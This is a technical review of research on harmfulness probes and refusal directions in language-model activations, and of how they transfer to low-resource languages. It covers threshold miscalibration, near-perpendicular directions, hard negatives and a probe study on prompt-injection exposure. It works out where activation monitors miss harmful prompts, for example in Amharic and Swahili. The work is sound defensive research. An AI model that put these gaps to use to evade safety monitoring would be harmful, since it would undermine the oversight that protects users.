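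Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's figure to harmful prompts that lie close together but not far from the harmless ones. The silhouette score is a ratio, so it can rise because a cluster is tight as well as because it is distant. Suppose A = 4 and B = 6 in one language, so s = 2/6, or 0.33. If every distance in another language is a quarter as large, then A = 1 and B = 1.5, and s is still 0.33. But in the second language harm moves an activation only a quarter as far, which may be too little to trigger a refusal or to reach a threshold set on English prompts. A model that barely understands Yoruba might well give all Yoruba prompts similar activations, and the silhouette score would not show this.

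The silhouette score can also be low when a linear probe would work well, because it uses distances in the whole activation space, while the probe uses one direction. Suppose that activations have 3,584 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and that harm moves them by 10 along one line. Two prompts in the same cluster are then typically √(2 × 3584) ≈ 84.7 apart, and two in different clusters √(2 × 3584 + 100) ≈ 85.3 apart. The silhouette score is below 0.01, although a probe along that line would have an AUROC of practically 1. Real noise isn't spread so evenly, but a drop in the score from 0.496 to 0.218 doesn't mean that a probe loses half its accuracy in German.

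Wang and colleagues also point out that they measured the layer where refusal is triggered, which comes after any recognition of harm. They observed that harmful prompts the model answered lie between the refused harmful prompts and the harmless ones. Given where they measured, this could equally mean that the model represents the harm in those prompts more weakly, or that it is less inclined to refuse them even though it represents the harm just as strongly in an earlier layer or at an earlier token.

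### Why English directions transfer to Bashkir but not back

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that comparison. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* adds Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the same method on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

Strengthening the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful prompts that the model answered in all three added languages, to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The Belarusian direction also transferred well to most target languages, including English, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions did not. At the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01.

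This asymmetry makes sense because estimating a refusal direction requires examples of the model refusing in the source language, while using the direction requires only that the model's behaviour in the target language depend on the same internal mechanism. The model refuses many harmful prompts in English but answers about nine in ten in Bashkir, so there are few Bashkir refusals to learn from. The method also discards harmful prompts that show no sign of refusal and chooses the layer by a vector's effect on refusals, so both steps have little usable data in Bashkir.

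A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Write the estimated direction as a true part of length s and a sampling error of length e at right angles to it. The cosine between the estimate and the true direction is then:

s / √(s² + e²)

With e = 1, a language with a strong signal (s = 4) gives a cosine of 0.97. A language with a weak signal (s = 0.25) gives 0.24, so most of its estimated vector is error. Separate errors in Bashkir and Tajik would be unlikely to point the same way, which would explain why each language's direction also fails on the other.

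Error is probably only part of the explanation. The English direction works best at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction lines up best with English around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. So some signal exists in both languages, and part of the failure may come from looking for it at the wrong layer.

The paper concludes that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any language, but this is too strong given its own figures. Because some languages have few refusals left, it reports the share of remaining refusals that an intervention removes. The Tajik direction removes about 30% in English and 63% in Belarusian, compared with 1% and 25% for the Bashkir direction, so the Tajik direction does have a weak effect. The measure is unstable in Bashkir and Tajik because so few refusals remain. For Bashkir, a fall of 16 percentage points in the answered share gives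 a score of −1.30, which is hard to interpret. The results also come from one model and from machine translations, and the author was least able to check the Bashkir ones.

An English-trained harmfulness probe benefits from this asymmetry because the direction is easiest to estimate in English. If harm directions behave like refusal directions in this respect, a probe trained on a few hundred Bashkir prompts could do worse than an English-trained one, even on Bashkir.

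### A harm direction shared between English and Indic languages

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) measured harm and refusal separately in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends a token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

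They first trained a classifier at each layer to identify the language. Its accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, fell to 40% at layer 11, and was back at 96% by layer 18, the last layer. Chance is 17%, so layer 11 still contains some information about language, but much less than the first or last layer. The dip is deeper than Kim and Lee's averages of 85% to 96% would suggest, and it fits the three-stage account fairly well.

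The harm directions also line up at layer 11. The cosine averaged 0.90 between English and an Indic language, and 0.95 between two Indic languages. The vectors differed more in length. Before normalisation, the difference between the harmful and harmless means had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indic languages.

The harm direction u changes little between English and the Indic languages, but the signal strength a falls by a third or more. Projected onto the English direction, the gap between harmful and harmless Indic prompts is 0.90 times 22 to 25, or about 20 to 22.5. A threshold halfway between the English means would be 18.7 above the harmless mean. If harmless Indic prompts had the same mean score as harmless English ones, the average harmful Indic prompt would score only slightly above that threshold, and many harmful prompts with below-average scores would fall below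 it. So even a cosine of 0.90 doesn't make the English threshold safe to reuse.

The refusal direction looks quite different from the harm direction. Kompella and Mahajan computed it from the model's outputs, as the difference between cases where the model refused and cases where it complied. The cosine between this direction and the harm direction, pooled across languages, stayed within 0.10 of zero at every layer. The refusal direction's length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, so most of the change that accompanies a refusal happens in the later layers. Languages also share fewer harm-associated experts at layer 18 than at layer 11. Of the ten experts most associated with harm in English, five to seven are also in an Indic language's top ten at layer 11, but at most two are at layer 18.

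The two signals are still connected. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 throughout the model's reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, along with 4% of harmless ones. A random vector of the same length changed about 13% of the harmful cases. Adding the harm direction in a single pass didn't have this effect on the final layer. The model seems to detect harm in Indic languages, but often too weakly to lead to a refusal.

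These results may not generalise far. Sarvam's developers built the model for these five languages, so they don't show what happens when a model has seen hardly any text in a language. The model also writes out its reasoning before answering, mostly in English-script tokens, which may have contributed to the late refusal signal. Kompella and Mahajan found a similar late arrangement in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that check used a non-reasoning model and couldn't test their claims about how refusal builds up during generation. They regard the near-perpendicular geometry as model-specific.

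*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) has wider coverage, with 18 languages and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It pairs each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same sentence structure and length. With standard translations, probes trained separately for each language reached AUROCs of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest of four resource tiers. That includes Swahili, even though Qwen2.5-7B complied with 96% of harmful Swahili prompts and Aya-Expanse-8B with 95%. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in late layers.

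These probes read the last format token, where harm can still be decodable when the model is about to comply. Ifebi and colleagues trained and tested each probe in the same language, so a high AUROC in Swahili shows that harm is linearly decodable in Swahili but doesn't show that an English probe would find it. They report that the harm directions in the lowest tier are nearly perpendicular to the English ones. The matched pairs differ in a few replaced words, so a probe trained on them could learn which words tend to be replaced. Aziz and colleagues similarly distinguish decodability from behaviour across 23 languages.

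### Near-perpendicular directions in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports much less encouraging results for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the difference in activations between harmful and safe prompts in these languages was mostly unlike the difference in English. With literal translations, the cosines between the two differences ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, except for Swahili in Llama, at 0.46.

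The paper also measures how much of the English difference survives, taking length into account. If r_E is the English difference and r_L the one in another language, the retained share is:

(r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E) = cos(r_E, r_L) × ‖r_L‖ / ‖r_E‖

The retained share is 27% for Swahili in Llama and between −7% and 9% in the other African-language results. For Sarvam's Indic languages, it is roughly 53% to 60%. Dividing the retained share by the cosine shows that the difference vectors in the African languages are also shorter, at 28% to 60% of the English length. Both the strength and the direction of the signal have changed, and adjusting an English threshold cannot correct for a direction that is nearly perpendicular.

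The near-zero cosines could reflect missing refusal more than a failure to represent harm in these languages. The paper takes its vectors from the final input token. If that token belongs to the chat format, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the English vector there contains a large refusal component. The models assign a probability of only about 1% to any standard refusal in these experiments, so there is hardly any refusal in the other languages for the English vector to match. Comparing the vectors at the last request token, across all layers, would help separate harm from refusal.

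The paper gives one argument that its harm vectors are not just sampling error. It compares literal translations with versions that native speakers rewrote to suit the local culture, and within each language the two harm vectors have a cosine of 0.95 or more. However, both vectors subtract the same safe prompts, so anything unusual about those prompts shifts both in the same direction. Tokenisation may also affect the vectors, especially for Amharic, where the models split words into many fragments. The paper acknowledges that this probably distorts the geometry.

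### Can a sum be stable when its parts are not?

A harmfulness direction is an average over many prompts, and it probably combines several more specific signals. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2's harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of only 0.6 with its directions for other kinds of harm. If the specific signals change from one language to another, the overall direction might change too.

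Researchers study such signals with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned collection. An automated labeller describes each feature, for example as "violent content", based on the texts on which it is most active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that some features are specific to a language. A feature could conceivably accompany refusal in English and compliance in Japanese, and its English label would then be misleading.

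In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) compared which features were active in Gemma-3-27B across 300 everyday sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. For an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, the features active in both averaged 39% of those active in either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. About 15 features were active per sentence, so paraphrases shared roughly eight, while unrelated sentences shared three or four. The overlap was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 57%.

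Individual features were less dependable. Features labeled with a meaning missed that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Serbian Cyrillic as in the same text in Latin script. None of these features was chosen for detecting harm, so safety-related features could fail in the same way, but this result doesn't show that they do.

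A probe adds up the contributions of many features. If feature i has activity f_i and vector d_i, the score is approximately:

w · h + b ≈ b + Σ f_i (w · d_i)

Suppose that 20 features each add 1 to the score when active. On a harmful prompt, each is active with probability 0.9 in English and 0.6 in another language. On a harmless prompt, the probability is 0.1 in both. If the features are independent, this gives:

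| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a single feature | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average sum on harmful prompts | 18 | 12 |
| Average sum on harmless prompts | 2 | 2 |
| AUROC of the sum | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Harmful prompts with a sum above 10 | above 99.9% | 76% |

The sum still ranks the prompts almost perfectly, even though each part has become much less reliable. So unstable features don't rule out a stable direction. But the average score for harmful prompts falls by a third, and the English threshold of 10 now misses about a quarter of them.

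The result depends on the features failing independently, but they are likely to fail together if the model doesn't understand a request. If all 20 were active on 60% of harmful prompts and none were active on the other 40%, no useful threshold could catch that 40%. Features that change sign would do more damage, because each one subtracts from the score instead of adding nothing. Averaging also helps little if a probe puts most of its weight on two or three features.

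Whether the changes cancel out therefore has to be measured for each language, using the whole direction. At layer 11 of Sarvam-30B, they mostly cancel for the five Indic languages, since the cosine with English is still 0.90. For Twi, Hausa and Amharic in the smaller models, the near-zero cosines mean either that the changes don't cancel or that the relevant features are hardly active at that layer and token.

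## Separation, score shift and thresholds across 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested a single harm direction in 23 languages on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded how often these models refused the same prompts. Ten of the languages are high-resource, seven are mid-resource (Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean, Persian and Thai) and six are low-resource (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba). Each language has 260 harmful and 200 harmless PolyRefuse prompts for training, and a separate 572 harmful and 500 harmless ones for testing.

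The harmfulness direction comes from the final token and pools the ten high-resource languages. To choose a layer, Aziz and colleagues removed this direction from the model's activations at every token, including during the reply:

h ← h − (h · v) v

Removing the direction gives every activation a harmfulness score of zero. The layer was chosen because removal there reduced refusals in the high-resource languages the most. It was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. This choice favours a direction the model uses when it refuses, so the score may partly measure the model's tendency to refuse as well as harm.

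### Refusal falls further than detection

The models refuse far fewer harmful prompts in the low-resource languages, and Gemma holds up much better than the other two.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource | Harmless prompts refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
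| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The last column matters because a model can refuse for reasons other than harm. In Yoruba, Qwen refuses 43.5% of harmful prompts but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so the first figure alone would overstate its safety. In Amharic, it refuses 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals there are practically no guide to whether a prompt is harmful.

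OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini served as an automatic judge, labelling each reply as a refusal or non-refusal. In a check of 600 replies in the low-resource languages, human annotators agreed with it 92.5% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over replies that only the judge had labelled as refusals, so the true refusal rates in those languages are probably a little lower than measured. The judge's instructions also count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that the tested model gave useful help with harmful requests the rest of the time.

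The choice of judge matters even more in a few better-resourced languages. Llama refuses 57% of harmful Japanese prompts according to GPT-4o-mini, 65% according to the safety classifier Qwen3Guard and about 95% according to another classifier, PolyGuard. The three figures are similarly far apart in Korean. I therefore wouldn't read much into Llama's apparent weakness in Japanese. The main gap doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini, though, because using Qwen3Guard instead changes each model's average for four of the low-resource languages by less than 4 percentage points.

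Aziz and colleagues scored the test prompts with the pooled direction and compared the scores with the prompts' labels, so the detection results don't depend on a judge. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. That includes Qwen in Amharic, where the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts but the model's own refusals do not.

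The Amharic case also partly addresses the concern about how the layer was chosen. Qwen refuses harmful and harmless Amharic prompts about equally rarely, so a score that only predicted actual refusals would have an AUROC near 0.5 in Amharic. The score could still reflect a tendency to refuse that is too weak to affect the reply, but the model must process the two kinds of prompt differently.

An AUROC of 0.85 is still modest for a monitor. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the means catches 77% of harmful prompts and flags 23% of harmless ones. A threshold that flags only 1% of harmless prompts catches about 19% of harmful ones.

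### Two ways for harmful scores to fall

In all three models, harmful prompts score lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The consequences depend on whether harmless prompts also score lower, as they would with a language offset, or score the same, as they would with a weaker signal.

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful prompts are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and in English the harmless mean is 0 and the harmful mean is 4. A threshold of 2 catches 97.7% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless ones. Now suppose that in another language, either both means fall by 2 or only the harmful mean does.

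| | English | Both means fall | Only the harmful mean falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mean | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Harmful mean | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| Caught at the English threshold of 2 | 97.7% | 50% | 50% |
| False alarms at that threshold | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Threshold halfway between the means | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Caught at the halfway threshold | 97.7% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
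| False alarms at the halfway threshold | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The probe catches half of the harmful prompts at the English threshold in both cases, so the detection rate alone doesn't distinguish them. Moving the threshold restores the English performance only if the mean scores of harmful and harmless prompts have both fallen.

Harmless prompts alone are enough to distinguish these two cases, and they are much easier to collect than harmful requests in a language such as Khmer. An operator could score a few hundred ordinary requests in the new language and compare their mean with the English one. A mean near −2 would point to a shift of the whole language, and the operator could lower the threshold without seeing any harmful examples. If the mean were near 0, lowering the threshold would flag more harmless requests than in English.

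The published evidence suggests a mixture of shifted scores and weaker signal. Aziz and colleagues emphasise the fall in the harmful scores and describe low-resource projections as smaller in magnitude, which sounds more like a weaker signal than a uniform shift. Shifting all of a language's scores equally leaves AUROC unchanged, so wherever AUROC is well below its high-resource level, the gap between the harmful and harmless means must have shrunk or the noise must have grown. But Aziz and colleagues plot the scores by resource tier, and a plot that pools six languages can't show which of them have mainly shifted and which have mainly lost signal.

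*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* gives a clearer example of a language offset. In Llama, Swahili activations have negative dot products with the English direction, although the difference between harmful and safe Swahili prompts is partly aligned with it (the cosine of 0.46 mentioned earlier). Harmful Swahili prompts therefore score higher than safe ones on average, but from a much lower baseline.

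Aziz and colleagues read the final token too, so a lower score might also reflect missing refusal rather than a weaker harmfulness signal. The same is true of the near-perpendicular directions in the African languages.

### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

Aziz and colleagues next asked how many labelled examples it takes to correct the threshold. For each low-resource language, they took b harmful and b harmless training prompts, chose the threshold that worked best on them and applied it unchanged to the test prompts. With b = 0, the threshold came from the high-resource languages. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds.

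Their measure is the F1 score, which combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts that the probe flags, FP the number of harmless prompts it flags, and FN the number of harmful prompts it misses. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1, but one that can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones can still score well above 0. With 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, flagging everything gives 1144 / 1644, or 0.70. Catching half of the harmful prompts with no false alarms gives only 0.67, although most operators would prefer it.

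The threshold set on high-resource languages often fit the low-resource languages poorly, especially in Qwen and Llama, and resetting it with one or two examples per class often improved F1. Keeping the pooled direction and resetting the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from the same few examples, though new directions improved as the number of examples grew.

A few examples are enough to correct a threshold because it is a single number. Suppose both means fall by 2, as in the case above, and an operator sets the threshold halfway between the scores of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The threshold depends on which prompts are chosen, but on average the probe catches about 95% of harmful prompts and flags about 5% of harmless ones, compared with 50% of harmful prompts caught before. With two examples per class, these rates improve to about 96% and 4%, close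 to the best possible.

A direction in Qwen has 3,584 coordinates. If harm moves activations by 4 and each coordinate has independent noise of standard deviation 1, the difference between one harmful and one harmless activation has a cosine of only about 0.05 with the true direction, and a probe along that difference has an AUROC of 0.55. With 32 examples per class, the cosine is still only about 0.26 and the AUROC 0.77. Real noise is concentrated in fewer dimensions, so real estimates should be better, but reusing a direction already estimated from thousands of prompts still has an advantage.

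The repair works much less well in Llama. Aziz and colleagues also fitted a classifier to the main axis shared by the ten high-resource directions. Its F1, averaged over the low-resource languages and over budgets from 0 to 64 examples per class, was 0.866 in Gemma, 0.781 in Qwen and 0.680 in Llama. The Llama figure is slightly below the F1 from flagging every prompt. Using several directions helps somewhat, but even a ten-direction classifier with 32 target-language examples per class misses 32% of harmful low-resource prompts in Llama, compared with 15% in Qwen and 9% in Gemma.

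A shifted threshold probably doesn't explain those misses, because the threshold had already been reset. Either Llama represents harm more weakly in these languages or the probe measures it in the wrong place. The choice of layer could be part of the problem. Aziz and colleagues chose layer 10 for its effect on refusals in high-resource languages, and a different layer might detect harm better in Burmese or Yoruba.

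The success with one or two examples was also on a fairly easy target. A threshold that maximises F1 on a balanced set can produce many more false alarms than would be acceptable in a deployed monitor. To hold false alarms at 1%, an operator has to know where the top 1% of harmless scores begins, and two harmless examples give almost no information about that. Even 100 would include only one such score on average. Several hundred harmless prompts per language would be a more realistic minimum, though the operator wouldn't need matching harmful ones.

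A threshold that works for one kind of prompt can work poorly for another, even in the same language. Tsatsos trained probes on one set of English prompts and tested them on a set written by different people, using the default threshold of p = 0.5. The probes flagged roughly a third of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A threshold calibrated on PolyRefuse prompts translated into Sinhala may therefore need adjusting again for the requests Sinhala speakers actually make.

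### Probes trained on English alone

The pooled direction has an advantage over an English probe, because averaging over ten languages should weaken whatever is peculiar to any one of them. Aziz and colleagues compared it with an English-only direction, but only by removing each one and counting refusals. Removing the pooled direction from the middle layers brought refusal of harmful requests in the high-resource languages close to zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Removing the English direction had a smaller effect in Qwen and Gemma and a similar one in Llama. This suggests that the English direction captures less of what the languages share, but the experiment didn't test how well an English probe detects harm.

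Balani and Panda measured that directly, using AdvBench prompts as the harmful examples and Alpaca instructions as easy negatives. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, among other models, so their AUROCs can be compared with the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues found for the same model.

| Language | Harmful prompts Qwen refused | Harmless prompts Qwen refused | AUROC of the English-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
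| English | 89.5% | 0.4% | 1.000 |
| French | 85.1% | 1.0% | 1.000 |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 1.2% | 1.000 |
| Mandarin/Chinese | 81.3% | 0.4% | 0.999 |
| Arabic | 82.5% | 1.0% | 1.000 |
| Hindi | 66.3% | 3.4% | 1.000 |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | 0.991 |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | 0.977 |

The two studies used different prompts and translation systems, and Balani and Panda ran a compressed 4-bit version of the model, so small differences between their results mean little. In Swahili and Amharic, however, a probe trained on English ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly, while the model refuses few or practically none of the harmful prompts. That gap is far too large for the differences in method to matter.

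In the other model, Aya-Expanse-8B, the English probe scored at least 0.989 in the high- and mid-resource languages, 0.983 in Swahili, 0.977 in Telugu and 0.912 in Amharic. The best layer for English was the third of 32, which is surprisingly early for classifying a whole request by its meaning.

These figures may be somewhat too high, because Balani and Panda fitted the probe on all 450 English prompts and tested it on translations of the same 450. With 3,584 weights, a probe can partly learn the individual training prompts. If one of them asks how to forge a passport, the Swahili translation can get a high score because it shares that topic, even if the probe would miss a new Swahili request about something else. The English figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from cross-validation. Aziz and colleagues kept their training and test prompts separate, which may partly explain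 their lower AUROCs. Their simpler direction and larger set of languages may also contribute.

Balani and Panda also don't report detection rates at a fixed English threshold. A monitor using such a threshold could therefore miss half of the harmful Swahili prompts even with the 0.991 for Swahili, as in the case where both means fall.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports the probability of harm that an English probe assigns to prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. This probability depends on both separation and score shift. It was often low for Twi and Hausa, with isolated rises in late layers. It was higher for Swahili in Llama, and for Amharic in some layers of Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

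A language offset alone could lower the probe's probabilities, so low probabilities don't show that it fails to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. High probabilities don't show that it succeeds, either. In Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the Amharic harm direction is nearly perpendicular to the English one, so the probe may be giving high scores to Amharic prompts in general, including harmless ones. Reporting AUROC and the mean score on harmless prompts would show both how well the probe separates the prompts and whether the language shifts its scores.

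*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests transfer between English and Chinese on a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. On Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on English to detect whether the agent had encountered such instructions reached an AUROC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese. A probe trained on Chinese reached 0.976 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. The probes used the layer with the best average transfer between the two languages, so the transfer figures are slightly optimistic. On the other hand, the comparison involves more than a change of language, because the agent sometimes acted differently in the two languages, which gave about 12% of matched steps different labels. Chinese is also a high-resource language, and harmfulness probes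 transfer well to such languages too.

### Some harm information, or as much as in English?

In their current abstract, Aziz and colleagues say that a complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many low-resource safety failures. They have also made the stronger claim, which the paper's title suggests, that such failures "are not failures to represent harmfulness". Balani and Panda criticize this stronger claim, which they read as meaning that the representation is intact and the refusal gap is mainly a matter of calibration.

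The data support the weaker form of the claim well. An AUROC far above 0.5 requires some information about harm, or about something correlated with harm in these prompts. But it doesn't require as much information as in English. In the case with the smaller gap, AUROC is still 0.92 even though the separation is half as large. Aziz and colleagues also acknowledge that some settings may need new representation learning because the separation is weak.

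The models also differ too much for one diagnosis. Gemma seems to have a calibration problem at most in Swahili, since it still refuses 86.2% of harmful prompts and only 1% of harmless ones. Llama's representation of harm seems more likely to be weaker or differently arranged in low-resource languages, since even a recalibrated classifier misses a third of the harmful prompts. For Qwen in Amharic, the English-only AUROC of 0.977 suggests a calibration problem, but Balani and Panda measured it using harmless prompts that were easy to tell from harmful ones, and they argue that it would drop if the two were worded alike.

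## Harmless requests worded like harmful ones

The AUROC of 0.977 for Amharic measures how well the probe separates harmful AdvBench instructions from harmless Alpaca instructions. The two collections also differ in ways unrelated to harm, and a probe that detects any reliable difference between them will rank the harmful prompts above the harmless ones.

Punctuation is one such difference. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) reports that AdvBench prompts uniformly end in a full stop, while Alpaca prompts typically don't. A classifier that uses only the final punctuation has an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer strips it before running the model. Balani and Panda don't mention doing this. Translation systems usually keep a full stop or use the target language's equivalent, so the cue could survive translation into Amharic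 better than the meaning does. That would help explain why Balani and Panda's easy-negative probe works best at the third of 32 layers in Aya-Expanse-8B.

Length is another cue. Balani and Panda found that token count alone gives an AUROC of 0.688 on the AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. Phrasing can also be a cue, for example when all the harmful prompts are commands and the harmless ones are questions. *False Sense of Security* (2026), which Tsatsos cites, found that probes for malicious requests relied on instructional phrasing and trigger words, and that simple word-count classifiers performed as well as the probes.

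The influence of topic is harder to remove because a dangerous topic is evidence of harm. Suppose a probe's score rises by 3 when a request concerns a dangerous topic and by 1 more when it asks for something harmful, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Easy negatives are harmless requests on safe topics, and hard negatives are harmless requests on dangerous topics. Suppose also that in another language the topic still adds 3 but the harmful aim adds only 0.25.

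| | AUROC with easy negatives | AUROC with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| Other language | 0.989 | 0.57 |

The probe has lost three quarters of its response to the harmful aim, but with easy negatives its AUROC falls by less than 0.01.

Tsatsos tested probes in English on 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, a collection for studying needless refusals, and two sets of harmless prompts. All the probes had AUROCs between 0.944 and 0.998 when the harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions. When they were 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, the probes trained on four base models scored only 0.669 to 0.840, and a classifier given only the text scored 0.640. At their default threshold, those four probes flagged 0% to 3% of the Alpaca instructions and 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding prompts. The toxic prompts were the same in both comparisons,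 so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from the choice of harmless prompts.

### Matched requests in English

*The Entanglement Wall* tests this more strictly. For each of five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it fits a harmfulness direction on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts with the final punctuation removed. It then applies the directions unchanged to 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware instead of deploying it. Language models drafted the pairs, and the author reviewed each one by hand.

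The probes' AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary test prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the matched pairs. (Balani and Panda cite 0.590 to 0.690 for this work, but the current version reports the higher range for its main test.) With thresholds meant to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts, the probes flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Resetting the threshold on some of the pairs still left an error rate of 23% to 33% on the rest, averaged across harmful and harmless requests.

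Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same 200 prompts, made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones, so a more flexible probe alone doesn't solve the problem.

Training on matched pairs helps much more. For the three smaller models, classifiers trained on activations from some of the pairs reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the others. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes the harmful request in a pair from the harmless one, even though probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had not learned to use it. However, text-only classifiers also did well after training on matched pairs, and the activations gave no clear advantage over them on the 70 main pairs. Some of the improvement may come from regularities in how the language models worded the harmful and harmless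 requests.

The best-known collection of hard negatives is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), designed to find models that refuse safe requests because of alarming words. It contains 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, including homonyms, figures of speech, definitions and historical events. Small edits to these prompts, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", produced another 200 that are clearly unsafe. Each prompt is a one-sentence question.

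XSTest's safe prompts are hard negatives only when compared with XSTest's own unsafe contrasts. In *The Entanglement Wall*, the thresholds that flagged most of the harmless requests in matched pairs flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer used directions fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca to separate three standard sets of harmful prompts from XSTest's safe prompts, and found average AUROCs of 0.975 to 0.998. Those harmful prompts aren't edited versions of the safe ones, so a direction can still separate them by topic and phrasing.

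### The same comparison in nine other languages

Balani and Panda did this across languages. Their easy condition compares AdvBench with Alpaca, and the hard one they added uses XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. Prompt length gives an AUROC of only 0.534 in the hard condition. They translated both sets with a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. For each condition, they trained a probe only on English, at the layer that worked best in English.

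| Language | Tier | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | mid | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | mid | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
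| Hindi | mid | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, the average drop from the easy to the hard condition is 0.003 in English, 0.017 in the high-resource languages, 0.042 in the mid-resource ones and 0.276 in the low-resource ones. In Aya, the corresponding drops are 0.002, 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251.

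Balani and Panda describe each tier's drop as roughly ten times the previous one, but the ratios in Qwen are about 6, 2.5 and 6.5. The upper tiers also overlap, since Mandarin has a larger drop than Vietnamese in both models. The three low-resource languages are clearly separated from the rest.

For Qwen in the hard condition, the 95% confidence interval is 0.725 to 0.843 in Swahili, 0.666 to 0.899 in Telugu and 0.496 to 0.601 in Amharic. The probe can still partly separate harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili and Telugu, but it might be no better than chance in Amharic. The Telugu interval is about twice as wide as expected for 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, so its calculation may need checking.

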